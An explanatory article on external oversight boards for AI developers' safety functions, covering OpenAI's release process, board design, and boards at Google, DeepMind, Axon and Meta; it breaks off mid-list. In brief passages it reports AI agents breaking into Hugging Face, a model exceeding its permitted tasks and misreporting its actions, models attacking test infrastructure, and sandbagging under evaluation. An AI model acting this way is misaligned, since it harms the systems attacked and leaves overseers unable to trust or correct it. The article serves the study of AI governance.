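# External oversight boards for AI developers' safety functions: composition, independence and effectiveness

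## What outside boards are asked to do, and why their membership is disputed

An external oversight board examines or directs part of an organisation's work, and most of its members are not employees of that organisation. It may be permanent or temporary. Hospitals and banks have long had boards with outside members, and governments have set up similar bodies for nuclear power and company auditing. Technology companies began trying them for artificial intelligence in the 2010s. Interest grew in 2026, after AI agents that OpenAI was testing broke into the systems of Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models.

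An outside board at an AI developer oversees the *safety function*, the people and procedures inside the company that assess a model's dangers, set safeguards and advise on training and release. What the board can achieve depends partly on its *mandate* (what it may examine and what it may do about it), its *access* (the documents, systems and staff it can reach without the company's permission) and its *independence* (freedom from the company in appointment, removal, pay and decisions). People disagree most about who should sit on it. AI researchers will understand the tests but may share the assumptions of the people who ran them. Judges or doctors will come to the tests as outsiders, but they may not understand them at all.

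### From a test result to a release

OpenAI's *Preparedness Framework* (2025) describes the company's release procedure. Staff run automated tests on every major new model in three areas: biological and chemical weapons, cyberattack, and AI that speeds up AI research. They look for abilities that could lead to "severe harm", which OpenAI defines as the death or grave injury of thousands of people or hundreds of billions of dollars in damage. The results go into a Capabilities Report, which a committee of company leaders called the Safety Advisory Group uses to judge whether the model has crossed a "High" or a "Critical" threshold.

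If it has, staff compile a Safeguards Report, which lists how the harm could occur, the safeguards against each route, the evidence that they work and the remaining risk. The group then recommends release, asks for more evidence or finds the safeguards insufficient. The chief executive, or someone they designate, makes the final decision and may accept the remaining risk. The chief executive also appoints the group's members for one-year terms and can decide without them. The Safety and Security Committee of OpenAI's board can demand reports and review decisions, and the board can reverse them.

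GPT-6 Astra went through this process in the summer of 2026. According to OpenAI's *Path to Astra* (2026), it scored 100% on ExploitBench, a test of whether a model can turn known software flaws into working attacks. Staff worried that the model might have seen the answers in its training data, so they built a new test from 20 serious, more recently revealed flaws in V8, the engine that runs JavaScript in Google's Chrome browser. Astra still far outperformed its predecessor, GPT-5.6 Sol, and found and used two previously unknown flaws. In sessions led by human experts, it built an attack that escaped a browser's protective sandbox. OpenAI rated the model Critical, the first to reach that level, and delayed parts of its development and release while it strengthened the safeguards. OpenAI declared the safeguards sufficient on 1 September and released the model on 3 September, the date of its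 *Safety overview* (2026).

Later that month, according to *OpenAI shelves next-gen GPT-6.1 Astra model release over safety concerns* (Rai, 2026), OpenAI dropped an October launch of the newer model because it went beyond its permitted tasks and sometimes misreported its own actions. *Scrapping Astra 6.1 looks like a good call* (Jackson, 2026) credited OpenAI for the decision but objected that a private company should not be the one to make it.

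The rules are changing. eWeek's *OpenAI Overhauls AI Safety Controls as Models Reach ‘Critical’ Cyber Threshold* (2026) reported in August that OpenAI was preparing another version of the framework. By November, the company required a safety review before a model moved from research to employee use and another before its public release. OpenAI's *Managing frontier AI risk* (2026) still included the advisory group and the board committee.

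An outside body can enter this chain at several points. During testing, OpenAI may invite third parties to evaluate the model or attack its safeguards. At the advice stage, the Safety Advisory Group may ask independent experts to assess the evidence, including specialists in fields such as biological risk who have no background in AI. The company decides whether to make either invitation. A contract could also give an outside board a veto over the decision itself, and after a release the board could investigate accidents or hear complaints from staff. Testing requires mostly technical skill, while a board involved in the decision needs some power over the company's executives.

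### Overseeing, auditing and reforming

The word "oversight" covers three jobs that call for different people. *Overseeing* means checking whether the advisers' recommendation followed from the evidence and whether the executive had a good reason to depart from it. *Auditing* means testing claims. In September 2026 OpenAI described what outside evaluators would be able to examine. Punto Informatico's *OpenAI permetterà la valutazione dei modelli a terze parti* listed safety cases (structured arguments that a model is safe enough for a given use), safeguards, dangerous capabilities and serious incidents of misbehaviour by models. An evaluator who examines these can find a safety case faulty and still have no say over the release. *Reforming* means changing the organisation, for instance by altering who appoints the advisers or whom they report to.

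Auditing can matter even when the developer's own tests are honest. OpenAI gave its models very hard hacking tasks and a chance to attack the surrounding security infrastructure instead of solving them. GPT-5.6 Sol tried to do so in 56% of runs and Astra in none, and OpenAI called Astra its most aligned model to date. According to Mint's *OpenAI pauses GPT-6.1 Astra release over safety concerns*, the UK AI Security Institute, a government testing body, found Astra more likely than GPT-5.6 Sol to carry out simulated, unauthorised supply-chain attacks, which reach a target through software it relies on. The set-ups differed, so both results can be right, but an overseer who had seen only OpenAI's figure would have had a more favourable view of Astra than one who had seen both.

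### Five design questions

*How to design an AI ethics board* (Schuett, Reuel and Carlier, 2023) is the fullest guide to building such a board. It defines an ethics board as any collective body intended to promote an organisation's ethical behaviour, and covers the board's responsibilities, legal structure, membership, decision-making and resources. Its claims about risk are informed judgements rather than measurements, because they draw on a handful of existing boards.

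A board's responsibilities could include advising the company's directors, overseeing releases and publications, helping with risk assessments, reviewing risk management as a whole, interpreting the company's ethical principles and hearing whistleblowers. Schuett and colleagues consider the release decision one of the most important points for reducing risk. Advice to directors helps only if the directors understand risk and care about it, since the board usually cannot force them to act. Helping with risk assessments adds a layer of defence, but other teams may test less thoroughly once they count on the board to catch mistakes. Reviewing risk management as a whole is most useful in a company with no internal audit, though it takes time and expertise that most members will lack. Interpreting ethical principles does little if the company keeps them for public relations. Schuett and colleagues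 call the whistleblowing role very promising, but so delicate that it could make things worse.

The board can be a separate entity under contract to the company or a group of the company's own employees. A separate entity can bind the company through the contract, and its members are less influenced by internal incentives. It could also build expertise by serving several developers. However, it gets information more slowly than employees do, and employees know the company's habits. Senior management can disband an employee board, though, and its members have little protection if they argue for unwelcome measures. Roberto Tallarita of Harvard Law School, whose view Lawfare discusses, argues that no internal safety body will survive unless something in the company's basic structure can counterbalance the chief executive.

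Schuett and colleagues lean towards having a special committee choose the first members, because a bad initial choice can make the board fail. After that, the board is more independent if it chooses its own new members. Nobody should be able to remove a member over a substantive decision. Most existing boards had between 10 and 20 members. Technical, ethical and legal expertise should all help, and varied backgrounds make it more likely that somebody spots an unprecedented risk. Full-time members would understand the company better, but qualified people are scarce and usually have other work.

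A high quorum or majority requirement makes a board less likely to act, and a board that cannot call its own urgent meetings cannot respond to an emergency. Schuett and colleagues think that boards with binding powers probably reduce risk more, though the company can still disobey and pay for the breach of contract. In 2023 they knew of only one ethics board with such powers, Meta's Oversight Board, which rules on content on Facebook and Instagram. A board without binding powers can still publish its view, or its members can resign in protest.

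An external board needs money and information. Direct funding gives the company leverage over the board, so it is safer for the company to pay into a trust years ahead. Information is harder to secure because the board relies on public material and whatever the company shares. The company may withhold, delay or slant information, or bury the important part in a long document. Schuett and colleagues recommend cross-checking several sources, including trusted employees, internal auditors and outside assurance firms.

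Among the options they favour for reducing risk are an external structure and binding decisions, but they expect companies to resist both. They were writing for companies that act voluntarily, whereas a legislature could make both mandatory.

### Insiders, outsiders and experts

Arguments about membership often run two distinctions together: whether a person belongs to the company, and whether that person knows the field.

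| | Expert in AI safety | Not an expert in AI safety |
|---|---|---|
| **Works for the company** | The engineer who runs its cyberattack tests | Its finance director |
| **No job at the company and no financial tie to it** | A university researcher who studies how models deceive their testers | A retired judge |

An *outsider* is anyone in the bottom row of the table. A *lay member* is a board member with no professional training in the field, such as the judge. A *practitioner* works, or has recently worked, in the trade under oversight. Practitioners have no cell of their own because they appear in both rows. An engineer at a rival developer, for example, is a practitioner and also an outsider to the company being overseen. The university researcher may be an expert who has never been a practitioner.

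Real people don't fit neatly into these categories. Paul Christiano led alignment research at OpenAI (work on making AI systems act as people intend) from 2017 to 2021, according to the OpenAI Foundation. He then founded a research nonprofit and advised the US government's Center for AI Standards and Innovation. In September 2026 he joined the boards of OpenAI and its nonprofit, as Axios' *OpenAI adds AI safety official to its board* (2026) reported. He is clearly an expert, but whether five years away had made him an outsider depends on the length of the *cooling-off period* required between working at a company and overseeing it, and on whether any financial tie remains. Expertise also depends on the question. When OpenAI re-formed its safety committee in 2024, Engadget listed its members as a machine-learning professor, a chief executive, a retired general and a corporate lawyer. On military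 security, the general may well be the expert.

### The competence argument

The case for including practitioners starts with the problem that an overseer who cannot interpret a test result has to ask the tester what it means. For example, a lay member would probably have taken Astra's perfect score on ExploitBench at face value, and it took someone who knows how models learn to ask about contamination. That error would have led to too much caution, but misreading a reassuring result is more dangerous. When Astra made no attempt to attack the infrastructure in OpenAI's test, a specialist would want to know whether the model could tell it was being tested and whether its training had covered very similar situations. OpenAI lists "sandbagging", a model's tendency to behave differently under evaluation than in real use, as a risk it is still learning to measure.

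A company could evade the framework in ways that a lay board would not recognise as technical. An incremental update to an existing model goes through the full process only if the model's abilities have grown unexpectedly. In doubtful cases, the company's own advisory group decides whether the rules cover a model. A lay board could therefore scrutinise every report it received without asking which models had no report.

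Membership can also affect a board's authority, and a lay board could give correct advice that has no effect. Schuett and colleagues expect senior people with subject knowledge to find it easier to win trust, get information and influence decisions, especially on boards that can only advise. Engineers will explain a problem to someone who can help solve it. People who hold confidential information also tend to discount advice from those who lack it, because they assume the adviser would think differently with the same information.

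### The capture argument

*Capture* is the process by which an overseer comes to serve the interests, or share the assumptions, of those it oversees. It requires no dishonesty. A captured overseer can sincerely believe that a model is safe, which makes capture harder to detect than lying. One cause is selection. Researchers who think a technology too dangerous to build are less likely to join the companies building it and more likely to leave, so those who remain and rise are disproportionately people who believed the risks were manageable. Social and financial pressure has a larger effect. A practitioner's friends work in the field, the next job will probably come from it, and past employment may have left the practitioner with shares in a developer. These pressures can easily sway judgments about whether an AI system is safe, because the question is open and competent people read the evidence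 differently.

The decision also involves judging how much risk the public should bear, which is not a technical question. Knowing how to measure a model's hacking ability gives nobody special standing to make that judgment. The executive who signs off a release accepts the remaining risk on behalf of people who never agreed to it. Schuett and colleagues describe deciding what level of risk is acceptable as one of the hard parts of risk assessment, and add that AI companies are often detached from the people their systems affect most.

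OpenAI's refusal to release GPT-6.1 Astra counts against the strong version of this argument, that insiders cannot say no. Insiders refused based on their own tests and at a commercial cost. But they did so after a summer of publicised break-ins, and a single refusal doesn't show how many earlier models insiders had approved too easily.

Much of the dispute is about whether a board's lack of expertise or its lack of impartiality is easier to fix. One argument for lay boards is that they can hire technical advisers, while a board of practitioners has no similar way to become impartial. The counterargument is that the advisers come from the same small field, so a lay board may take on the bias it was meant to avoid without being able to recognise it. Formal models of expert advice describe a similar trade-off between an adviser's knowledge and bias. Expert and lay overseers alike also depend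 on the company for access. In November 2026 OpenAI admitted specialist assessors from four outside organisations. In Boise State Public Radio's *OpenAI announces new AI safety program; researchers worry it won't be enough* (2026), the researcher Sydney Von Arx complained that none of them could read the company's internal messages and that only two seemed free to talk to employees. OpenAI replied that assessors could ask to speak to staff it had not already approved.

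### Three tests of effectiveness

Past boards offer better evidence than either argument alone, and there are three questions to ask about each. The first is whether the board found something that insiders had missed or ignored. A board needs skill to find a danger that insiders missed. If insiders knew about the danger and did nothing, the board needs independence, and perhaps only the courage to repeat in public what staff are already saying in private.

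One test of a board's effectiveness is whether the organisation changed. A damning report that is ignored fails this test, and so does a mass resignation that leaves the company's plans as they were. Credit is hard to assign, because organisations also change for their own reasons. After the Hugging Face break-in, OpenAI cut its training systems for frontier models off from the live internet. If a board had recommended exactly that a week earlier, it would now look very effective, even if its advice had played no part in the decision.

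An outside board may need to check whether a reform has lasted, because management can undo it without an announcement by moving staff or altering a reporting line. The Financial Times reported that OpenAI had disbanded its preparedness team, which assessed catastrophic risks from its models, in July 2026. OpenAI disputes this and says the team remains (Constantin, 2026, *OpenAI preparedness team*). An outside board that had secured the creation of such a team would need enough access, years later, to establish which account was true.

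## Outside boards at Google, DeepMind Health, Axon and Meta

Between 2016 and 2020, Google, DeepMind, Axon and Meta each set up a board of outsiders to examine part of their work. The boards had different kinds of members and different access and powers. Only Meta's board has survived in its original form, and some of its members now recommend it as a model for AI developers.

### Google's Advanced Technology External Advisory Council

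In March 2019 Google named eight people it had chosen to advise it on the ethics of AI and other new technologies. They included the philosopher Luciano Floridi, the computer scientist Joanna Bryson, the former diplomat William Burns, the head of a drone company and Kay Coles James, president of the Heritage Foundation, a conservative think tank. Google planned four meetings that year on subjects such as face recognition. The members would discuss the issues Google brought to them, and Google was free to ignore their advice.

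The council never met. One member withdrew within days, and more than 2,000 employees petitioned Google to remove James because of her statements about transgender people and immigrants. Google shut the council down about a week after announcing it, as Schuett and colleagues recount.

Google's council ended too early to show whether its members could have overseen anything, but it supports the warning that a bad first choice of members can cause a board to fail. Choosing well is hard because a council meant to reflect the range of public opinion will almost always include somebody whom many of the staff find objectionable. A company that picks the members itself also has to defend each of them, and Google gave up doing so within days.

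### DeepMind Health's Independent Reviewers

DeepMind, a London AI company that Google had bought in 2014, opened a health unit in 2016. Its main product was Streams, an app that warned hospital staff when a patient showed signs of acute kidney injury. The unit used patient records from the Royal Free, a London hospital trust. That spring, press reports about how many records the unit held caused a public dispute. In July DeepMind appointed nine Independent Reviewers. They included Richard Horton, editor of the medical journal *The Lancet*, and Julian Huppert, a former member of parliament, who became chair. Most knew medicine, technology or public life well, and none worked for DeepMind.

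DeepMind chose the reviewers but did not pay them. They could question staff, read documents and spend a budget on outside specialists. They could not stop a project, but they could publish their opinions of it, and did so in two annual reports.

For the first report, in July 2017, the reviewers hired a security firm to examine DeepMind's systems. They criticised the company's original agreement with the Royal Free as unclear and said DeepMind should have involved patients and the public earlier. The same week, the UK's Information Commissioner, who enforces data protection law, ruled that the Royal Free had broken the law when it gave DeepMind about 1.6 million patients' records. Journalists had uncovered this problem, the most serious one, before the reviewers started. The reviewers added a detailed public account of how DeepMind Health worked, which outsiders would otherwise have lacked.

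In their second report, in June 2018, the reviewers asked how DeepMind Health intended to make money and how far it could stay independent of Alphabet, Google's parent company. They also warned that it might gain too much power over hospitals that came to rely on its systems. Five months later DeepMind announced that the Streams team would move to Google, and the panel ended. DeepMind explained that it had designed the panel for a British unit and that Streams would now be part of a global effort.

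The reviewers identified the right danger while there was still time to act on it, which most boards fail to do. They also had good access and no pay to lose. But their mandate covered only one unit of the company, and management could end it by moving the unit. An AI developer could do the same to a board attached to a particular safety team.

### Axon's AI Ethics Board

The American company Axon makes Taser stun weapons and body cameras for the police. In 2018 it set up an AI ethics board of computer scientists, lawyers, civil liberties advocates and people who had worked in policing. This last group had experience in the field of Axon's customers, not in Axon's own industry. Axon convened the board, decided which products to bring to it and could dissolve it. The members could advise and publish reports.

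In 2019, Axon's ethics board advised the company not to put face recognition on its body cameras, because the technology was too unreliable and made more mistakes with some ethnic groups than others. Axon agreed. This is one of the clearest cases of a technology company following an ethics board's advice, although the advice was fairly easy to follow because Axon had no such product on the market.

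In 2022, a majority of the board voted against a small trial that Axon had asked it about, in which police would use drones carrying Tasers. Soon afterwards, a gunman killed 19 children and two teachers at a school in Uvalde, Texas, and Axon announced that it would develop Taser drones for use in schools. According to Schuett and colleagues, Axon had not consulted the board about this plan, and nine of the eleven members resigned.

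Axon paused the project. The members' objections probably contributed, but the plan had also drawn wide public criticism, so we can't tell how much difference they made. A threat to resign may restrain a company for years, but once members resign, as these did, they lose any further influence. Axon later set up a new body, the Ethics & Equity Advisory Council, which comments on a limited number of products and has racial equity as one of its main concerns.

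### Meta's Oversight Board

Meta's board has lasted longer and has far more money. The company's chief executive, Mark Zuckerberg, had suggested the idea of a "Supreme Court of Facebook", according to *The Meta Oversight Board’s Human Rights Future*, an article in the *Cardozo Law Review*. Meta, then called Facebook, launched the board in 2019 to review its decisions about which posts to remove or leave up. The board's founding purposes concerned free expression and other human rights on social media, not the safety of AI models.

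Meta's Oversight Board had 20 members in July 2026 (Oversight Board, 2026). Paolo Carozza, a co-chair, and Kenji Yoshino are law professors, while other members come from journalism, communication research and human rights work. Meta excludes its own employees and their spouses, former employees and majority stakeholders in the company. These rules make the members outsiders, but few are laypeople. Many of the disputes concern free speech and its limits, and a constitutional lawyer may well know more about these than the Meta employee who made the original decision.

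Meta chose the Oversight Board's first co-chairs and worked with them to choose the first members, and the board has since had the main say over its membership. Meta cannot dismiss members. It pays for the board through a trust under Delaware law and cannot take the money back if it dislikes a ruling. By 2025 it had put in more than $200 million, according to The A.V. Club's *Meta's Oversight Board sounds pretty blindsided by Zuckerberg's fact-check ending decree*, which cites TheWrap. Carozza announced in *META REAFFIRMS COMMITMENT TO OVERSIGHT BOARD WITH ADDITIONAL FUNDING* that Meta has since added enough to keep the board running through 2028.

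In a single case, members of Meta's Oversight Board can read the disputed post themselves, and Meta answers their questions about how it handled the post. For wider inquiries, they depend much more on what Meta discloses. In September 2021 the *Wall Street Journal* published leaked documents about cross-check, a programme that gave posts by prominent users extra review before Meta could remove them. The board then complained that Meta had not been fully forthcoming about the programme, and Meta asked the board for an opinion on it.

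In the inquiry that followed, Meta provided diagrams, statistics and statements about how the programme worked, The Verge (2022) reported. Alan Rusbridger, a board member and former newspaper editor, believed that many people at Meta sincerely wanted to protect journalists and civil society, but concluded that cross-check was not doing so. It protected a small number of people who did not know they were on the list. Meta agreed to act immediately on cross-checked posts that looked severely harmful and to reduce the backlog. It rejected five recommendations, The Verge reported, including a public label for some of the accounts that benefited.

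Meta's staff already knew about cross-check. The board contributed a careful public analysis and some reforms, but it could begin this work only after an employee had leaked the documents. Its members were paid and appointed independently, but that did not give them a way to discover what the company had not told them.

**What the board can decide.** Users who have exhausted Meta's own appeals can go to its Oversight Board, and Meta can refer cases too. The board hears a tiny fraction of the millions of requests it receives, and a decision can take months, according to *Meta isn’t setting its Oversight Board free just yet* (April 2026). Meta must carry out a ruling on a post unless doing so could break the law, according to the board's *Improving how Meta treats people and communities around the world* (2024). The board can also recommend changes to the rules that apply to billions of users.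 Meta must answer these publicly within 60 days but, according to its *Oversight Board recommendations*, does not have to follow them.

The Oversight Board's best-known case concerned Donald Trump, whose accounts Meta suspended indefinitely after the attack on the US Capitol in January 2021. That May, the board agreed that he had broken the rules by praising the rioters, but it ruled that Meta's own rules did not allow an indefinite suspension. It required Meta to choose a penalty that followed those rules but left the choice to the company, which set the suspension at two years.

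*The Meta Oversight Board and the Empty Promise of Legitimacy*, an article in a Harvard law journal, objects that the board exists at Meta's whim and that even the rulings described as binding technically bind no one. Meta follows them because it promised to, and because publicly breaking that promise would embarrass it.

### How many recommendations Meta has carried out

The board's published figures do not agree. In *What AI Companies Can Learn from the Oversight Board* (2026), Yoshino and Lemos, both board members, report more than 200 decisions and more than 300 recommendations. They say that Meta has adopted about 75% of the recommendations in whole or in part, by the board's own count. In September 2026 the board's home page still listed more than 250 recommendations, with 60% "implemented or in progress". The home page may be older, or the two figures may measure different things.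 They imply that either about 150 or about 225 recommendations have had some success.

Both figures probably overstate the board's influence. Meta uses the label "implementing in full" both for recommendations it has carried out and for those it says it will carry out. "Implementing in part" can mean that Meta agrees with the overall aim and will do some related work. A percentage based on these labels includes promises as well as results, and it gives a clearer sentence on a help page the same weight as a new appeals system.

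The Oversight Board keeps its own table of progress and is more sceptical. After Meta's automated systems removed a post about breast cancer symptoms, the board asked Meta to regularly conduct an internal audit of a representative sample of automated removals, so that it could reverse mistakes and learn from them. According to the table, Meta either reported that it had done this or described it as work it already did, but published nothing that would let the board confirm the claim.

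Of all the board's recommendations, that one comes closest to reforming an AI developer's safety function. The board asked for a permanent procedure inside the company for finding an automated system's errors, but could not establish whether the procedure existed. Meta and the board have also agreed to move from quarterly to twice-yearly progress reports, partly because the teams that carry out the recommendations were short of resources.

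Meta's Oversight Board criticised the company's rules on manipulated media for asking whether someone had used AI rather than whether the result was deceptive, and Meta overhauled its labels. In a later case, several users reported a fake AI-generated video of damaged buildings in the Israeli city of Haifa. Thubron's *Oversight Board urges Meta to toughen rules on AI-generated content and deepfakes* reports that Meta did not review the video and that it had no high-risk label until the board stepped in. The board caught something that Meta's procedures had missed, and traced it to a wider weakness, which was that Meta often relied on users to declare that they had used AI.

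### The policy change of January 2025

In January 2025 Meta ended its professional fact-checking programme in the United States and relaxed its rules against hate speech about immigrants and LGBTQ people. It also stopped searching for many kinds of rule-breaking posts and began to rely on users to report them. Meta made these changes without the board's input, and they affected far more posts than the board could review in decades.

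A coalition of more than 250 advocates, researchers and fact-checkers argued that Meta had abandoned any pretence of oversight and called on the members of its Oversight Board to resign together (Engadget, *Civil society groups urge Meta's Oversight Board to resign in protest*). Axon's board had resigned in this way, but Meta's members stayed, and Carozza said that they were already working on the new hate speech policy (Engadget, *The Oversight Board will weigh in on Meta's new hate speech policies*). They later criticised Meta for announcing the changes hastily and for publishing nothing about whether it had first studied the effects on human rights.

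Staying gave the board's members a chance to influence Meta's next step. Meta had replaced fact-checkers with Community Notes, in which users write corrections and an algorithm publishes those rated helpful by people who usually disagree with each other. When Meta considered taking the system abroad, it asked the board for advice. The board advised against introducing it at all in some countries, as reported in The Decoder's *Meta's own supervisory body warns that Community Notes are no match*. Meta had published only about 900 notes in the first six months of the American programme. Over an equal period in the European Union, it had used fact-checkers' work to label about 35 million Facebook posts. The two figures count different things, since one note can cover many copies of a claim, but the difference is still very large.

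The board thus had a say about expansion only after the company had made the larger decision at home. An AI developer's board would be in much the same position if the developer consulted it about which countries should get a model, but not about whether the model was safe to release.

On 20 October 2026, Meta's Oversight Board reported "recurrent enforcement failures" before the US midterms and during Brazil's presidential election, according to The Korea Times' *Meta's board signals 'recurring' failures in election content moderation* (2026). Meta had temporarily deactivated the Instagram account of No Kings, a protest movement against President Trump, and some advertisements for the Brazilian president, Luiz Inácio Lula da Silva. Meta blamed automated systems and technical errors, and denied favouring either Brazilian candidate. The board thought the decisions about Lula's advertising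 accounts should have gone to an internal team of specialists.

The board had raised part of this problem after Brazil's 2022 election, when it asked Meta to develop a way to measure how well its election work succeeded and to publish the results. Exame's *Comitê da Meta diz estar preocupado com 'falhas recorrentes'* (2026) quotes a statement in which the board complained that Meta still had no public measures of that kind four years later. Meta often cited how many accounts it had removed, but that number measures how active its systems were, not how often they were right.

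### What carries over to AI developers

Several parts of the design would work at any company. An AI developer could pay into an irrevocable trust, give up the power to dismiss board members, promise to answer every recommendation by a deadline, and let the board publish its reasons. At OpenAI, where the advisory group's recommendations go to the chief executive, a duty to respond publicly would make it much harder to overrule a warning quietly.

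Most of the evidence in a content case is in the post, which 20 lawyers, journalists and academics can read for themselves, but the evidence about an unreleased model is test results that the company produced, on a system nobody outside the company has used. Legal training is little help in judging whether to trust those results.

Timing also matters more for an AI developer than for Meta. The Oversight Board usually rules after a post has gone up or come down, and Meta can still reverse its decision. A developer can withdraw a model from its servers, but it cannot undo a cyberattack already carried out with it. If the developer has published the model's weights, the numbers that make it work, it cannot recall the copies. A board that takes months over a case would therefore have to work before release, under pressure from a company with a launch date.

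The board has already tried its methods on AI models, and in July 2026 it published tests of ten, including models from OpenAI, Google, Anthropic, xAI and Meta. The testers asked for protest material and political satire about various governments, and the models treated requests about governments that restrict speech differently from requests about more permissive ones. Some models cited local laws as a reason to refuse, although the testers were in Australia, where those laws do not apply. Engadget's *The Oversight Board says leading AI models might be restricting free expression* noted that the board has no formal way to influence the companies it tested. The study suits the members' expertise, and they needed no inside access because they could question the models directly. Checking whether a developer has properly tested an unreleased model for hacking ability would require inside access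 and different skills.

### What the board's members propose for AI companies

Yoshino and Lemos wrote in response to an essay by Dario Amodei, Anthropic's chief executive. They agree with him that AI needs legislation, but think that legislators will always lag behind the technology and that companies also need independent bodies. Carozza and another board member, Suzanne Nossel, had argued in *What AI Companies Can Learn From Social Media's Tribulations* (December 2025) that AI companies should learn from social media's mistakes.

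Yoshino and Lemos want three things. The overseers should be independent of the company and drawn from many parts of the world. They should judge the company by standards that it cannot change for its own convenience, such as international human rights law or commitments it has made in advance. And the public should be able to see what they decide, how they decide it and what the company does in response. As a minimum, the authors ask for:

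- irrevocable funding;
- fixed, staggered terms, with removal only for cause;
- members from around the world;
- published decisions with reasons;
- a defined remit that can adapt to new problems, and a duty to act;
- a clear line between binding decisions and advice, with a public response to both.

They apply these standards to Anthropic's Long-Term Benefit Trust, which appoints a majority of the company's directors, and object that its governing agreement is secret and its trustees serve for only one year. Nossel has made a related complaint about the "constitution" that Anthropic wrote to guide its model Claude. In *Claude's Constitution Needs a Bill of Rights and Oversight*, she calls the document heartening and deeply alarming. According to Yoshino and Lemos's summary, she objects that it has no enforcement mechanism and does not recognise users' rights.

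The campaign continued into the autumn. Nossel's *Tying Tech to the Mast* (2026) draws on her time on the Oversight Board to assess what effective AI oversight would require. On 1 October the board published *Yes, AI Requires Independent Oversight, But We Have To Design It Right* (2026), an open letter to the people building AI.

The members of Meta's Oversight Board have direct experience of outside oversight, but they also have an interest in whether other companies adopt it. The board wants to work for other companies, and a second client would bring it money and credibility while Meta's investment is dwindling. By April 2026 Meta had declined to move forward with that plan, according to GigaLaw's *Meta's Oversight Board Considering Changes Based on AI*, although Meta's *H2 2025 Report on the Oversight Board* calls the board increasingly well placed to serve the whole industry. As of July,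 no other company had publicly shown interest.

Some of the proposed conditions have worked at Meta. Members have criticised the company repeatedly and kept their seats, and their published reasons let others check both their arguments and Meta's replies. The funding is irrevocable in that Meta cannot reclaim what it has paid, but the money announced so far lasts only through 2028, and the board will need Meta to agree to provide more before then. An AI company could avoid this by paying much more at the start or by committing by contract to renew the funding automatically.

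The proposal about standards is weaker. Yoshino and Lemos give Meta's community standards as an example of commitments that could hold a company to account, yet in January 2025 Meta rewrote important parts of those standards without consulting the board. A company can't change international human rights law, but that law offers little guidance on whether a 2% chance that a model could help with a major cyberattack is acceptable, or whether the 2% is a good estimate. Developers' own safety thresholds are more precise, but the developers can change them.

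Meta's obedience to binding decisions in 200 cases is weak evidence that an AI company would obey an order to hold back its best model for six months, because restoring a post costs Meta almost nothing. Meta's responses to more expensive recommendations are better evidence. It has accepted some, refused others and left a few unverified. A developer that lost a large sum with each week of delay would have more reason than Meta to disobey, or to argue that a release fell outside the board's remit.

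The minimum list leaves out three things that the earlier boards turned out to need. The first is a right of access to documents, systems and staff. Meta's board learned the full importance of cross-check from a leak. The second is a duty for the company to consult the overseers before a major change, which neither Axon nor Meta did when it mattered most. The third is technical expertise. The list includes members from many countries, but no requirement that any of them, or anyone on their staff, be able to assess a model's safety tests.

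## OpenAI's board and its Safety and Security Committee

Unlike the boards at Google, DeepMind Health, Axon and Meta, OpenAI's board could dismiss the head of the company, and it did so in November 2023. Within days the chief executive was back and most of the directors who had removed him were leaving. OpenAI has since given safety oversight to a committee of directors with the narrower power to delay or stop a model's release. The committee's chair has testified that it formally asked for a delay twice. In 2026 the committee faced a different kind of problem, an attack led by a model that OpenAI never meant to release.

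### The dismissal of Sam Altman

OpenAI started in 2015 as a nonprofit laboratory. Donations did not cover its costs, so it set up a company that could take investors' money but was controlled by the nonprofit's board. Investors could not elect or remove the directors, who chose their own successors. In *The Promise and Perils of Nontraditional Corporate AI Governance*, McDonnell and Rozenshtein (2024) explain the hope that directors would be freer to put safety before profit if shareholders could not replace them. The drawback is that nobody outside such a board can correct its mistakes.

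On 17 November 2023 the board dismissed the chief executive, Sam Altman, saying he had not been "consistently candid" with it. He returned four days later, after a staff revolt and heavy pressure from investors (Stokel-Walker, 2026, *Who Has the Power to Stop an AI Company?*). Microsoft, OpenAI's largest investor, had offered jobs to Altman and the company's president, Greg Brockman. More than 700 of OpenAI's roughly 770 employees signed a letter threatening to follow the two men to Microsoft unless the directors resigned. Many of these employees owned shares, and the crisis put a planned sale of those shares in doubt.

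Nobody seriously disputed the directors' legal power, but the company's value lay in people who were free to leave. McDonnell and Rozenshtein expect that many of the top researchers would have gone to Microsoft if Altman had stayed there. Their work would then have continued at a company with no nonprofit board above it, so even a director who thought Altman unfit to run OpenAI had a safety reason to take him back. Of the directors who had voted to remove him, only Adam D'Angelo, the head of Quora, kept his seat, and he later joined the safety committee.

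An independent review concluded that a breakdown in trust, not concern about AI safety, led to Altman's dismissal. Helen Toner, an AI safety researcher and one of the directors who lost their seats, described that breakdown in 2026 when she testified in co-founder Elon Musk's lawsuit against OpenAI for abandoning its nonprofit mission. She said the company routinely failed to tell directors about major developments, and that they learned of ChatGPT's launch from social media (Daily Journal, *OpenAI board learned of ChatGPT launch on social media, former director testifies*, 2026). She also called the nonprofit's mission "deeply related" to safety (Courthouse News, *AI safety gets spotlight in Musk OpenAI feud*). Musk lost (KTVU, *Federal jury verdict sides with OpenAI's Altman over Elon Musk*), but the case concerned his own claims, not how well Altman had informed the board.

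Toner's account and the review's conclusion can be reconciled. Outside directors run no tests of their own, so they cannot oversee safety if they cannot rely on what the chief executive tells them, even when no particular model worries them. The board had expertise, since it included Toner and OpenAI's chief scientist, Ilya Sutskever, but it lacked reliable information and the support of the staff.

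### From an advisory panel to a power over releases

OpenAI (2024) announced its Safety and Security Committee on 28 May, shortly after it began training its next major model. Four directors led the committee: Bret Taylor (chair), D'Angelo, the lawyer Nicole Seligman and Altman. Five senior employees also joined, including the chief scientist and the heads of preparedness and security. The committee's first task was to review OpenAI's safety procedures within 90 days. It could only make recommendations to the full board, and Altman, as chief executive, was helping to write advice about his own decisions. After Paul Nakasone, a retired general, joined in June, six of the ten members worked for OpenAI.

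The insiders left the committee when the review ended. In September the committee recommended independent governance of safety, and the board agreed, according to OpenAI's *An update on our safety & security practices* (2024). Zico Kolter, who directs the machine-learning department at Carnegie Mellon University, became chair, and the other members were D'Angelo, Nakasone and Seligman. Together with the full board, the committee could delay a release until OpenAI had addressed their safety concerns. The committee reviewed the safety tests of o1, a model that reasons at length before it answers. OpenAI also promised that the committee would approve a single framework for all the company's launches.

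The committee still depended on OpenAI for its information. The company's leaders would brief members on the tests of each major model, and members would also meet representatives of the safety and security teams, so they would not hear only from the leaders. OpenAI did not promise that members could choose which documents to read or which employees to question.

### The terms agreed with California and Delaware

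In October 2025 OpenAI turned its business into a public benefit corporation, a form of company whose directors must weigh a stated public purpose alongside shareholders' interests. The nonprofit, now called the OpenAI Foundation, kept control and about a quarter of the shares. The attorneys general of California and Delaware supervise charitable assets and could have objected. They agreed not to, on conditions. The California Attorney General's *Memorandum of Understanding* (2025) contains these terms:

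- The committee belongs to the nonprofit. A contract gives it "an effective approval right" over the commercial company's actions on safety and security.
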